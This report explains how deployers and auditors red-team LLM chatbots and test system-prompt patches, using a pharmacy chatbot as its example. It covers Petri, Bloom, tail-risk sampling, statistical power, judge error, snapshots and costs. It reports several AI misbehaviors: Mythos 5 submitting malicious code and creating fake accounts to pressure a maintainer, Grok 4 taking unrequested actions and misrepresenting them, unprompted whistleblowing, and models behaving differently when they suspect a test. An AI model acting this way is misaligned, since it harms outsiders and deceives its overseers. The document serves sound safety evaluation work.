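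In *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character*, Rahn, Qi and colleagues (2026) search for categories of question likely to cause trouble in real use. They argue that fixed test sets miss rare failures, while optimizing individual prompts produces strings that real users are unlikely to type. They tested seven models against 12 principles of good conduct. One category consisted of requests for essential items for surviving in prison, and GPT-4.1 mini responded by enthusiastically recommending illegal weapons. A category is more useful than a single question for writing a patch, because it describes what the patch has to cover.

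### Agents that hold whole conversations

SURF sends one message at a time, so it would miss a conversation that drifts from sunscreen to morphine. Petri, which Anthropic released in October 2025, has a language model, called the auditor, carry on the conversation. The tester writes a short instruction called a seed, such as "play a parent who asks about opening hours and gradually works round to a child's dose". The auditor plans a scenario, writes a system prompt, plays the user and invents the results of any tools the target calls. If an approach fails, the auditor can return to an earlier point and try another. A judge model then scores the finished transcript for faults such as deception and sycophancy.

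Anthropic first ran 111 seeds on 14 leading models through public APIs. Average scores for misaligned behavior, on a scale from 0 to 1, ranged from about 0.15 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 to about 0.44 for the worst model. The transcripts were often more informative than the scores. When a model had broad access to a fictional company's files and permission to act alone, it sometimes tried to report wrongdoing to outsiders, even when the company was only dumping clean water into the ocean. The researchers then changed the scenario one feature at a time. Removing the permission to act alone sharply reduced this reporting in every model they tested. Deployers can use this result directly because they write the system prompt that grants the permission.

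Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) raised the number of seeds to 181. Two auditor models ran each seed once, and three judges from different companies scored the 362 conversations, giving 1,086 scores for each target. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 did best. Grok 4 stood out for taking actions nobody had asked for and then misrepresenting them when questioned.

Models that realize they are being tested may behave better than usual. Anthropic made the seeds more realistic and added a classifier that has the auditor rewrite implausible messages before the target sees them. On Claude models, the two changes together lowered the rate of expressed test awareness by a median of 47.3%. The researchers relied on cases where a model mentioned the test in its reasoning, and they have no firm evidence about unexpressed awareness. Outside auditors have more difficulty checking for test awareness because newer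 Claude models return no reasoning text by default. The added realism also led some models to stop misbehaving only because they no longer noticed the opportunity, which the researchers had buried among routine material.

Anthropic has since handed Petri to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, so that others will see the tool's results as neutral. The third version has an add-on that tests a model with the system prompt and surrounding software of a real product. According to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, a full run has more than 170 seeds with up to 30 turns each, or up to roughly 5,000 turns with the target in total. It usually takes a few hours. Meridian Labs also warns that providers may block accounts that send too many harmful requests, so an auditor needs to get permission beforehand.

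### What a count of failures says about frequency

Petri's scores don't show how often a fault occurs in real use, because they depend on how many seeds could provoke it, a number Anthropic calls "largely arbitrary". Its companion tool, *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal et al., 2025), comes closer by generating many scenarios for one chosen behavior and measuring how often and how severely it appears. In a test, Anthropic used system prompts to give Claude models ten odd habits, and Bloom distinguished the altered models from the ordinary ones for nine of them. The tenth was self-promotion, and a manual review found that the ordinary model promoted itself about as often. But Bloom still measures rates in invented scenarios rather than among a pharmacy's customers.

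For a rate that applies to customers, the pharmacy has to draw questions at random from real traffic. If each answer fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of seeing no failures in n answers is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives

p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

If 3,000 queries produce no failures, the tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. At that rate, a service that answers ten million requests a day could still produce 10,000 failures daily. To lower the bound to one failure a day, the tester would need about 30 million queries without a failure.

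The bound also assumes that the judge catches every failure. If the judge catches only half, the bound doubles to 0.2%. Repeating questions weakens the bound as well. If the pharmacy asks 300 questions ten times each, and the danger lies in a few unusual questions that nearly always fail, the pharmacy can conclude only that such questions make up less than about 1% of traffic.

An adaptive search gives no such bound, because it concentrates its queries where failures are likely. If it finds 60 dangerous answers in 5,000 queries, the 1.2% failure rate applies only to those queries, and the rate among customers could be far higher or lower. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, point out that optimization can find failures too rare to matter in practice, and can also miss common ones by searching the wrong kind of input.

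The pharmacy can combine the two approaches. If the search shows that questions giving a child's weight are risky, the pharmacy can count these questions in its logs and test a random sample of them. If they make up 0.2% of traffic and 30% of them are answered with a dose, this fault alone affects 0.06% of answers, or six of the 10,000 given each day. The total failure rate must be at least that high.

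### Failures that appear after thousands of tries

A model can also fail only very rarely on a given question. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 plainly harmful requests to five open-weight models, with no tricks to get past their safety training. Llama-3.1-8B's most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of the requests. After 10,000 random answers to each request, 74.0% had produced at least one harmful answer. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. Llama-3.1-8B looked safer than Qwen2.5-7B at first, but less safe after 1,000 answers per request.

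With so many answers, even rare judge errors matter. A judge that wrongly flags one safe answer in 10,000 has a 63% chance of flagging at least one of 10,000 safe answers. Olmo's low figure suggests that the judge made errors less often than that on its answers, but some of the 74.0% for Llama could still be false alarms.

Angell and colleagues reduced the number of answers needed by sampling from an altered model that is more likely to misbehave. They weighted each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. Suppose the original model gives a particular harmful answer once in 10,000 tries and the altered model gives it once in ten. In 500 tries, the altered model produces it about 50 times, and each one counts as a thousandth. The estimate is 50 × 0.001/500, or one in 10,000, which matches the original model's rate. This method,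 called importance sampling, matched brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. But it requires changing the model's internal activity and reading its exact probabilities, so an outsider can't use it on a closed model.

### Forecasting from a small test

Jones and colleagues use a small test to predict how likely the worst question in a much larger set is to produce a bad behavior. They measure this probability for each question in the test, even if it is only one in a million. If p is the highest probability among n questions, they find that −log(−log p) rises roughly in a straight line with log n. They fit the line to the ten riskiest questions in the test and extend it to larger n.

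Suppose the worst of 100 questions produces a dose with probability 10⁻⁴, and the worst of 1,000 does so with probability 10⁻³. The exponent shrinks by a quarter, from 4 to 3. If we extrapolate along a straight line, it shrinks by another quarter with each tenfold increase in the number of questions, to 2.25 and then about 1.7. The worst of 10,000 questions should therefore produce a dose about 0.6% of the time, and the worst of 100,000 about 2%.

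The researchers tested this on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the untuned versions of both, using requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 questions to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 questions. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they give false reassurance.

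Most of these tests used the exact probability of a given answer, which can be computed in a single run of the model. Outsiders can't get this from the leading APIs. A smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku needed only text. The researchers took at least 100 answers to each question and counted those containing a telltale keyword. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst question would succeed more than half the time. At 100 answers each, a test of 1,000 questions takes 100,000 queries, though the researchers suggest reducing this by stopping early on questions that look safe.

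The forecasts assume that future questions resemble the test questions, and the researchers did not study what happens when they don't. A flu outbreak could change what parents ask the pharmacy, and an attacker will change tactics after each refusal. The tests also increased the number of questions by at most about a thousandfold, so a forecast from 1,000 questions to billions assumes that the line stays straight far beyond the tested range.

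### Turning failures into tests for a patch

Suppose a search gives the pharmacy 40 questions that seem to get a dose. A pharmacist reads the answers and removes the false alarms. The pharmacy then repeats each remaining question and tries it in other wordings, to separate lasting faults from chance results. Murray and colleagues did this on a large scale. For each fault, they took the top 45 questions, wrote 20 variants of each and sampled 100 answers to every variant. This came to 90,000 answers per fault, more than the search itself usually needed. In most cases, the model still failed tens of percent of the time on average, and rewording the questions lowered the rate only slightly.

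An auditor who finds failures through the bare API also needs to retest them in the finished product. When the researchers repeated their search on Claude models with Anthropic's published system prompts in place, they still found some failures, but far fewer, and these were harder to reproduce. In a separate test on the open model Tülu 3, one fault became less common when even unrelated conversation came before the question. So a question that causes no failure in a long chat may still cause one as an opening message.

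Next, the pharmacy groups the confirmed failures by cause, such as doses by weight or doses in capfuls. It adds harmless questions that resemble each group, such as one about the weight of a parcel, so that a patch can't pass by refusing everything. The pharmacy puts some groups in the feedback set for the prompt search and holds others back to test whether the patch also works on faults that weren't used in the search. It then reruns the red-teaming search on the patched chatbot, because the old failures show only whether the patch stops the faults it was built for.

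The developer can also use these failures to repair the model itself. Murray and colleagues traced some of Tülu 3's faults to its published training data. For instance, about 250 examples of correcting false claims about inventors had taught the model to reject true claims too, and adding examples of true claims reduced the problem. Only the developer can trace and fix a closed model's faults this way, so an auditor helps much more by reporting a whole group of failures, with the wordings that do and don't trigger them, than by reporting a single bad answer.

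Even a developer that can retrain its model may improve the model's test results more than it corrects the underlying fault. Anthropic, describing its work on automated repairs, cautions that evaluations like Petri are "only proxies for real-world misalignment" and that the repairs may have damaged abilities it did not measure.

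## Testing whether a patch works and lasts

By this stage the pharmacy has confirmed a list of failures through red-teaming and has a patch, perhaps a rewritten system prompt, that seems to stop them. It still has to find out whether the improvement is real and how long it will last on a model that someone else controls.

### Why rare faults take thousands of queries

Suppose the patch halves the rate at which the chatbot gives doses, from 2% to 1%. Let p₁ and p₂ be these two rates, and let n be the number of independent queries to each version. The measured difference between the versions has a standard error of

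SE = √{[p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)]/n}.

By the usual 5% standard, a difference is significant if it lies more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. Measured differences scatter around the true one, and 80% of them clear that line if the true difference is another 0.84 standard errors above it. The true difference therefore has to equal 2.8 standard errors, which gives

n = 2.8² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)]/(p₁ − p₂)² = 7.84 × (0.0196 + 0.0099)/0.01² ≈ 2,300

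queries per version. The 80% is the power of the test, meaning its chance of detecting an improvement of this size.

The number of prompts needed roughly doubles each time the fault rate halves. Distinguishing a 1% fault rate from a 0.5% rate requires about 4,670 prompts per version, according to Kaur (2026) in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. None of the eight public test suites that Kaur audited has 80% power for that comparison. AdvBench, a widely cited set of 520 harmful requests, has 22.6% power.

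An automated search makes many such comparisons, usually with far fewer queries for each. With 200 questions per prompt, the pharmacy would expect four failures from a prompt with a 2% fault rate and two from one with a 1% rate. The safer prompt would tie or look worse about 27% of the time. Testing 40 prompts with 2,300 queries each would take 92,000 queries, compared with 8,000 for the toy search over system prompts at the start.

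The pharmacy can use fewer queries by testing questions on which the chatbot fails more often. If the chatbot gives a dose in answer to 20% of questions about a child's weight, about 200 queries per version are enough to detect a fall to 10%. The result covers only those questions, so the pharmacy has to weight it by their share of real traffic.

Putting the same questions to both versions also reduces the number of questions needed. If the patch fixed half the failures and never caused a new one, about 780 questions would give roughly 80% power. The pharmacy would expect about eight fixes, and even six fixes with no new failures would be unlikely to occur by chance. In practice the reduction is smaller, because a chatbot's answers vary between runs and some questions will fail only after the patch by chance.

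Paraphrased questions provide less information than the same number of independent questions. If the questions come in families of m similar wordings, and results within a family have correlation ρ, then n questions provide about as much information as n/[1 + (m − 1)ρ] independent ones. In one of Kaur's examples, m is 25 and ρ is 0.1, so the divisor is 3.4. The pharmacy would then need about 7,800 queries per version instead of 2,300.

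### The luckiest of a hundred prompts

Suppose a search produces 100 prompts that all truly fail 2% of the time, and the pharmacy tests each one 200 times. A given prompt passes all its tests with probability

0.98²⁰⁰ ≈ 1.76%,

so the chance that at least one of the 100 does is

1 − (1 − 0.0176)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 83%.

If a search tests 100 prompts on 200 questions each, and every prompt has a true fault rate of 2%, one prompt may have no failures by luck. The search would pick that prompt, although it is no safer than the other 99. The usual upper bound after a test with no failures, 3/n, would put its fault rate below 1.5%. This is wrong because the bound doesn't allow for choosing the luckiest of many results. On 200 fresh questions, the chosen prompt would fail about four times.

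The 83% assumes that the prompts' luck is independent. If they all face the same 200 questions, and a few of those questions are hard for every prompt, the chance of a perfect score is lower. Marchenko and Somov (2026), in *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific*, use a method that allows for this and needs only the stored answers:

1. Draw a new test set at random from the old one, allowing repeats, and use it for every prompt.
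2. Calculate each prompt's gain over the starting prompt on this set, and subtract the gain it had on the original set. The remainder is noise.
3. Record the largest remainder among all the prompts.
4. Repeat this thousands of times and take the average, which is the gain that the best prompt would show by chance if none were truly better.

They applied it to prompts that told Gemma 3 12B, an open-weight model from Google, to label online comments as toxic or harmless. They scored each prompt by its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on toxic comments and its accuracy on harmless ones) on whichever of eight identity groups had the worst result. The best of 36 prompts gained 1.9 percentage points, but chance alone would give the best of 36 a gain of about 2.7. When the task was deciding whether one sentence contradicts another, the best gain was 3.8 points, compared with 1.4 expected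 by chance, so that improvement was probably real.

Test results also depend on how the data is grouped. A pharmacy might reasonably want a patch to help the customers its chatbot serves worst, such as those who write in another language. But each group contains only part of the test data. When Marchenko and Somov split the sentence-pair examples into ten random groups, the number of optimized prompts with a significant gain in the worst group fell from 17 to zero, even though the model's answers were the same.

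A worst-group score can also hide a real improvement. In a test on six languages, one prompt raised accuracy on Amharic, originally the worst, by 6.1 points. German then became the worst, so the worst-group score rose by only 2.4 points, which was within noise. The pharmacy should therefore track the score of the group that started worst as well as the lowest score.

### Held-out questions

A held-out test uses questions that played no part in the search. The pharmacy already has a feedback set for proposing revisions and a selection set for choosing among them. It needs a third set, which it uses only once, to test the final choice.

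Several recent studies let us compare a prompt's gain on the data used to select it with its gain on held-out data. *SPLICE* (2026) evolves prompts for tasks that include rating the sentiment of film reviews. *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026) followed 17 optimized prompts on several benchmarks. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026) tested the optimizers GEPA and SkillOpt. The table gives the gains in points.

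| Study and task | Gain on selection data | Gain on held-out data |
|---|---|---|
| *SPLICE*, sentiment of reviews | 5.9 | 0.1 |
| *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, average of 17 prompts | 7.9 | 5.2 |
| SkillOpt, competition mathematics | 6.0 | 3.6 |
| SkillOpt, questions that combine several documents | 15.6 | −3.2 |

The held-out gain was smaller every time, but by very different amounts, so the pharmacy can't correct for the bias by always subtracting a third. Even a large gain can be unreliable, since the 15.6-point gain became a loss on held-out examples. In the 17-prompt study, the optimizer also learned from the selection examples, so luck explains only part of that gap.

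Very small selection sets are especially unreliable. In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026), two prompts each got 16 of 24 development examples right, but their scores differed by more than eight points on 120 held-out examples. *The Price of Choosing Examples* (2026) analyzes this bias theoretically, including an extreme case in which the procedure also chooses which examples count towards the score. If it chooses k scored examples from a store of n, the measured error can fall to zero while the true error approaches 1 − 2k/n, which is 98% for 100 examples chosen from 10,000.

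Gains from a patch can survive a good held-out test. *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026) selected a prompt on 24 tasks, then tested it on 500 tasks that shared no topics with the search tasks. The average score rose from 0.702 to 0.781, a smaller gain than on the 24 tasks, but well beyond chance. This supports the pharmacy's plan to hold back whole groups of failures instead of a random tenth of its list.

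A held-out set becomes a less reliable test with repeated use. If the pharmacy tries 20 patches on it and launches the one that does best, the held-out set is now serving as another selection set.

The held-out questions also have to resemble the ones customers will ask. Kaur compared AdvBench and a similar benchmark with about 9,000 real chatbot queries, and found that the benchmark requests were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. Defenses tuned on fixed test sets have often failed against attackers who adapt to them.

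### Errors that fresh questions don't catch

Testing a prompt on fresh questions doesn't help if the judge overlooks doses in teaspoons, as in the first example of a prompt search. Suppose the chatbot gives a dose in milligrams 2% of the time under prompt A, and a dose in teaspoons 4% of the time under prompt B. The judge would give B a perfect score both during the search and on 2,000 fresh questions.

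This is over-optimization of the judge, which can also make best-of-N answers worse while their scores keep rising. Held-out questions protect against lucky results, but only a different judge, human or automated, can reveal this kind of error. The study of the deep-research agent used the same scoring system for the search and the final test, so it shows that the gain carried over to new topics but not that another judge would agree.

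Even a judge with no consistent blind spot adds noise. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) uses 5% as a typical rate at which Claude or Gemini, acting as a safety judge, reverses its verdict when run again. If each verdict is independently wrong with the same probability e, two runs disagree with probability 2e(1 − e). A 5% disagreement rate then implies that e is about 2.6%, which is higher than the fault rate the pharmacy wants to measure.

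With such a judge, a true fault rate p produces a measured rate of

p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e.

A true rate of 2% would appear as 4.5%, and a true rate of 1% as 3.5%. Most of the answers the judge flags would be false alarms, and the pharmacy would need about 6,700 queries per version instead of 2,300. These figures are only a rough guide because real errors probably cluster on borderline answers. They also leave out consistent errors, such as always overlooking teaspoons, because a judge that repeats the same mistake still agrees with itself every time.

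A second judge that did not guide the search should score the final candidates, preferably a different kind of model from another developer. In the study of toxic continuations, rescoring with a second classifier removed most of the embedding search's apparent lead over the next-best method on one model.

Human checks are practical if the pharmacy chooses carefully which answers to check. In a test of 2,300 answers with a 2% fault rate, the judge above would flag about 100. A pharmacist can read all of them and throw out the false alarms, which removes most of the noise. Missed doses are harder to find. If the pharmacist reads 300 random answers that passed and finds no dose, up to 1% of the passed answers could still contain one, which equals the patch's target fault rate. It is more efficient to read the answers on which the two judges disagree, along with any that contain a number or a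 word such as "spoon".

### Safer or only stricter

Many patches work by making a system more cautious about everything. The accuracy-first prompt that reduced sycophancy also made chatbots colder, and SmoothLLM's character scrambling made GPT-3.5-turbo worse at following ordinary instructions. These results cover more than refusals, and both show harm to ordinary users that counting dangerous answers would miss.

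Marchenko and Somov's toxicity experiments show how easily a prompt search can favor prompts that make a model stricter rather than better at the task. Of the 36 prompts tested on English comments, 31 significantly changed the model's accuracy on whichever kind of comment, toxic or harmless, it handled worse, but none significantly improved balanced accuracy over the whole test. The prompts mostly shifted the model's threshold for calling a comment toxic, which raised accuracy on one kind of comment and lowered it on the other.

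To separate better recognition of toxic comments from stricter flagging, the researchers wrote eleven versions of the starting prompt that differed only in the rule for unsure cases, from lenient to strict. On Amharic, one of the optimized prompts scored 5.1 points above the best of these versions with almost the same rate of false alarms, so it improved recognition and did not only make flagging stricter.

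The pharmacy can run the same check on its chatbot. It writes several versions of the line "If unsure, refer the customer to the pharmacist", ranging from relaxed to very cautious, and measures how often the chatbot gives doses and how often it refuses needlessly with each. An optimized prompt is worth keeping only if it leads to fewer doses than these versions at the same rate of needless refusals, because otherwise changing one sentence would have worked as well.

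Tests on harmless requests must also be large. By the formula above, detecting a rise in needless refusals from 5% to 10% takes about 430 harmless questions per version. XSTest, a public test for over-refusal, has 250, according to Kaur. The pharmacy can collect more from its own logs and add the harmless look-alikes it wrote for each group of failures. A judge or a pharmacist should also compare the answers before and after the patch, because an answer can be too vague to be useful without looking like a refusal.

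### Patches that the model has to follow

A filter in the pharmacy's own software runs on every answer, but an instruction works only if the model follows it. If the model has a 99% chance of following an instruction at each turn, independently of the other turns, it has a 26% chance of lapsing at least once in 30 turns. The pharmacy therefore has to test its patch late in conversations as well as at the start, and count the conversations that contain a lapse rather than the individual answers that do.

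Instructions can also conflict with the task the model is trying to finish. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) describes an unusually detailed example from July 2026, when the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing models' hacking skills. Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project unrelated to the test and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. No real-world harm resulted.

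In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the incident with simulated tools. When a task outgrows the amount of text a model can handle, agent software commonly replaces the history with a summary. The researchers added up to 16 statements to the summary just before the attack, indicating that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test and that the model was on the real internet. Then they either let the model continue or asked it about the situation.

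With about four edits, Mythos 5 said more often than not that the attack would be harmful and outside its task. With all 16 edits, it still attacked in every run. Five other models also frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. So the pharmacy has to test a patch by putting the chatbot in the situation and seeing whether it gives a dose, rather than by asking whether it would.

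Adding an outright prohibition to the summary worked better than giving the facts alone. When the summary also contained a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", Mythos 5 attacked in 3 of 25 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could be from about 3% to 31%, and even 3% is far too high for a rule that should have no exceptions. Järviniemi and colleagues note that such a rule would normally appear in the system prompt or the user's message. A model might follow it more reliably there, but the experiment didn't test this.

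A different change in wording helped teams of agents. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) had Claude models build a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions set a safety goal of catching at least 95% of cases, but also a cost limit that made this impossible, so the agents had to choose how much safety to give up. Programs built by a team of one manager and eight programmers generally caught fewer cases than those built by a single agent. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the gap was 59 percentage points.

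In one version, the manager named one programmer as safety lead, responsible for the finished system and free to edit anyone's files. Across the five models, this raised the share of sepsis cases caught by about 26 percentage points over the ordinary team. The gain was uneven on two of the models, and it became more reliable when the manager also wrote a safety specification. Group chat and mutual review did not reliably help, and neither did telling every programmer that they were personally responsible for safety.

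Agents on teams with a safety lead were more likely than those on ordinary teams to run the complete program on real data, notice that it missed patients, and try to fix it. These three behaviors accounted for 76% of the improvement from the safety lead.

Assigning responsibility may work better than supplying facts, but the two studies don't prove it because they used different models and tasks. A plausible explanation is that the edits told Mythos 5 something about its target and left it to draw the conclusion, while the safety lead had a specific job and the authority to do it. If the pharmacy used agents to process repeat prescriptions, it could compare reminding them that the patients are real with adding a separate agent that checks every dose and can stop the order. In either case, the pharmacy's own software should enforce the stop.

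Agent tests can also make a patch look more effective than it is. In 100 further simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, Opus 5 in 1% and Opus 5.5 in none. The newer Claude models were much more likely to suspect that someone was testing their alignment, so Järviniemi and colleagues could not confidently credit the improvement to better behavior. When Mythos 5 held back, its stated reasons were mostly practical obstacles, such as being unable to open an email account. If a test makes the harmful action difficult, a patched model may therefore hold back because of the difficulty rather than the patch.

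### Snapshots expire

Passing all these tests shows only that a patch works on the model tested. Deployers can delay model changes by using a snapshot, a fixed and dated version of a model, but snapshots don't last long. OpenAI will shut down the GPT-5 snapshot of 7 August 2025 on 11 December 2026, 16 months after its date, and recommends GPT-6.1 Sol as the replacement.

OpenAI will remove GPT-5 mini from its standard API on the same day, and GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4o mini in January. Jawad and Brunel tested their shield for system prompts on these three models, so their 2025 results will then cover only models that the API no longer offers. Anyone who uses such a shield will have to test it again, or run a new search, on a successor.

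OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before retiring generally available models and at least three months for specialized variants, but previews may get only two weeks. Safety or legal requirements can shorten any of these periods. OpenAI's list shows three months' notice for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, from 14 October to 14 January. The company advises customers to use the time to run typical requests on both the old and the new model. For the pharmacy, those requests should include its held-out dosing questions.

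Some customers doubt that a replacement model can preserve what they had. In *Deprecation notice*, a 2026 thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one user called GPT-5.1 "a proven assistant behavior that newer models have not fully preserved". Others objected to losing models they had spent a long time fine-tuning. These are individual complaints, but there is experimental evidence that optimized prompts can fail on another model.

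Four prompts had significantly helped the worst-off group on Gemma 3 12B, in either the language or the sentence-pair test. Marchenko and Somov ran them unchanged on GPT-4o mini and Qwen3-235B. All three models were about equally accurate with the starting prompt. None of the four gains held on either new model, and two of the prompts made at least one of the new models significantly worse than the starting prompt did. These reversals suggest that the search had fitted the prompts to Gemma's particular mistakes, because gains from pure luck should have shrunk towards zero instead.

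Optimized text sometimes still works on another developer's model, which is a harsher test than moving to the next version of the same model. GEPA's prompts for Qwen3 8B worked on GPT-4.1 mini, and an advisor trained with GPT-4o mini helped Claude Sonnet 4.5. A deployer can't tell in advance whether a patch will transfer, so every change of model calls for a new test.

An instruction can also become harmful because the new model is better. Anthropic advises developers who move to Claude Opus 5 to remove instructions, written for earlier models, that tell the model to verify or double-check its work. Opus 5 does this unprompted, and the old instructions make it check too much. It also writes longer answers than Opus 4.8 by default, so developers need to adjust their instructions about length.

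If the pharmacy's patch says "Check your answer twice for doses before replying", the line may have prevented failures on the old model, but on the new one it may prevent only a few or just waste effort. The pharmacy should test the new model with and without the line, and remove it only if the rate of answers containing doses stays the same. Repeating this test at each upgrade keeps the system prompt from filling up with repairs for faults that no longer exist.

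### Detecting a silent change

Providers announce when they will retire a model, but they can also change its software or safeguards without telling anyone. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, test for such changes by comparing two collections of answers, because single answers can differ even when the model hasn't changed.

The pharmacy could save a collection on the day it approves the patch and gather another later, using the same questions and settings. Let S(old, new) be the average similarity between an old answer and a new answer to the same question, and define S(old, old) and S(new, new) in the same way for pairs of different answers within one collection. The distance between the collections is

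D = S(old, old) + S(new, new) − 2S(old, new).

A simple measure of similarity worked well: the number of positions where two answers have the same token, or the same character if the tokens are unavailable. Suppose two old answers match in 30 positions on average, two new ones also match in 30, and an old and a new one match in only 20. Then D is 30 + 30 − 2 × 20 = 20. If the model hasn't changed, all three averages should be about the same and D should be close to zero.

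To judge whether the distance D is larger than chance would produce, the pharmacy mixes the two collections, then repeatedly splits them at random and recalculates D. If fewer than 5% of the random splits give a D at least as large as the original, the pharmacy counts this as a change.

With 25 questions and an average of ten answers to each, the test had a median power of 77.4% against changes such as storing the weights at lower precision or adding a hidden watermark to the text. It also usually detected a small amount of fine-tuning, even on unrelated material. Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, and found that the answers from 11 of them had a different distribution from those produced by the weights Meta had published. No one outside the developer has reference weights for a closed model, so the pharmacy needs its own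 saved answers.

A 5% false-alarm rate is too high for routine monitoring. A pharmacy that ran the test every week would get two or three false alarms a year from a model that never changed. It can repeat the test with new answers before acting, or use a stricter threshold, such as 0.1%, though that makes small changes harder to detect.

*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) used the test on "shadow APIs", unofficial services that claim to sell access to well-known models. Answers from one service's supposed GPT-5 and GPT-4o mini differed significantly from those of the official models. The study combined the test with a separate method of identifying models. According to the paper, passing the test doesn't prove that a service is faithful, because the test compares only the sampled answers.

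The same limit applies to patches. A change in writing style could trigger the alarm without affecting safety, while a rise from 1% to 2% in how often the chatbot gives doses could go unnoticed among 250 answers to general questions. The pharmacy should therefore also keep a small set of borderline dosing questions that the patched chatbot still gets wrong about 10% of the time. If it collects about 200 answers to these on approval day and 200 more at each check, it would have an 80% chance of noticing a rise in the error rate to 20%. It should then repeat the full test, because the borderline questions don't measure the fault rate among customers.

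## What deployers and auditors can achieve, and at what cost

Finding and testing a patch takes thousands of queries, and a deployer has to repeat much of the work when the model changes. The queries are fairly cheap, and an outsider's influence depends less on their price than on whether it controls a product, what the provider's terms allow, and whether anyone else will act on its findings.

### One product or none

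The pharmacy can act on a finding the same day. If the chatbot gives doses to parents who measure medicine in capfuls, the pharmacy can rewrite the system prompt, add a filter, or send every message about a child to a pharmacist. But these changes affect only the pharmacy's own chatbot. A rival chain that uses the same closed model still has the fault, and the developer's own app may too.

Nguyen and Tran-Thanh argue that small companies, public bodies and organizations in developing countries need this kind of control most, because they can't afford to retrain or adapt their safeguards for every new model. A filter in the deployer's own software carries over easily to a new model, but an optimized prompt may not, so deployers who rely on one may save less than expected.

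An auditor doesn't change what customers see, but it can prove that a fault exists and show that a fix is possible. With API access, a university team can build a rough copy of the chatbot, add a line to the system prompt, and publish the failure rates before and after. Pulipaka and colleagues did something similar with handwritten prompts against flattery. A developer can dispute whether the test questions resemble real use, but can't easily claim that nothing can be done.

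The university team doesn't know the pharmacy's real system prompt, so the pharmacy still has to repeat the test on its own product. If the developer instead retrains the model in response to the report, every customer benefits, including the rival chain's. The auditor can therefore have a wider effect than the pharmacy, but it depends on the developer to act.

### The price of a search

Consider a query with 1,000 input tokens, which cover the system prompt and the customer's question, and 500 output tokens. On Claude Opus 5, at $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, it costs

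1,000 × $5/10⁶ + 500 × $25/10⁶ = $0.0175.

A one-time prompt search of 5,000 queries then costs $87.50. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists the newer Opus 5.5 at $4 and $20, which lowers the cost per query to $0.014 and the cost of the search to $70. The same search would cost $140 on Claude Fable 5.2 and $175 on GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI lists at $10 and $50. It would cost $1.75 on either of the small models, Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna.

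Hidden reasoning can raise these figures. Anthropic bills reasoning as output even when the API doesn't return the text. If Opus 5.5 produces 1,500 tokens of reasoning before a 500-token answer, the query costs $0.044 instead of $0.014. Developers can switch reasoning off in Opus 5 except at the two highest effort levels, though a search should use the setting that customers will get.

The table applies both prices to the query counts of methods and tests from earlier sections.

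| Task | Queries | Opus 5.5, no reasoning | With 1,500 reasoning tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt search | 5,000 | $70 | $220 |
| Telling a 1% fault rate from 2% | 4,600 | $64 | $202 |
| Training a guide model | 32,000 | $448 | $1,408 |
| Red-teaming for one fault with SURF | 27,000–81,000 | $378–$1,134 | $1,188–$3,564 |
| Forecasting the riskiest question from text alone | 100,000 | $1,400 | $4,400 |
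| Bounding failures at one in ten million | 30 million | $420,000 | $1.32 million |

A small business or a university department can afford most of these, but few outsiders could afford strong evidence that a failure is extremely rare.

Anthropic halves the price of queries that a customer submits as a batch for later processing. This suits a search, because the test questions for each round can go out together. Caching, which discounts repeated text in the input, saves less because most of the cost is output. If 800 of the 1,000 input tokens are a system prompt that stays the same across questions, caching lowers the price of a query from $0.014 to about $0.011.

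The judge can be the cheapest or the most expensive part of the search. If a model judge reads 1,500 tokens and writes 50 for each answer, scoring 5,000 answers costs about $0.88 with Haiku 5.5 and $35 with Opus 5.5. A pharmacist who spent 30 seconds on each answer would need almost 42 hours, which would cost $2,500 at $60 an hour. The pharmacy should therefore expect to spend far more on expert time than on queries.

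### Paying again for every message

A method that runs a new search for each customer has very different costs. Suppose each search takes three rounds, each with two queries along each of eight random directions and one at the current point. That is 17 queries a round and 51 in total, which would cost about $0.89 on Opus 5 or $0.71 on Opus 5.5. With 1,500 reasoning tokens per query, the Opus 5.5 cost rises to $2.24. These prices are hypothetical because this kind of search adjusts embeddings, which commercial chat APIs don't accept.

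At 10,000 messages a day, the pharmacy would pay $7,140 a day instead of $140. It could cut the extra cost by searching only when a judge flags the first answer. If the judge flagged 1% of first answers, the searches would add about $71 a day.

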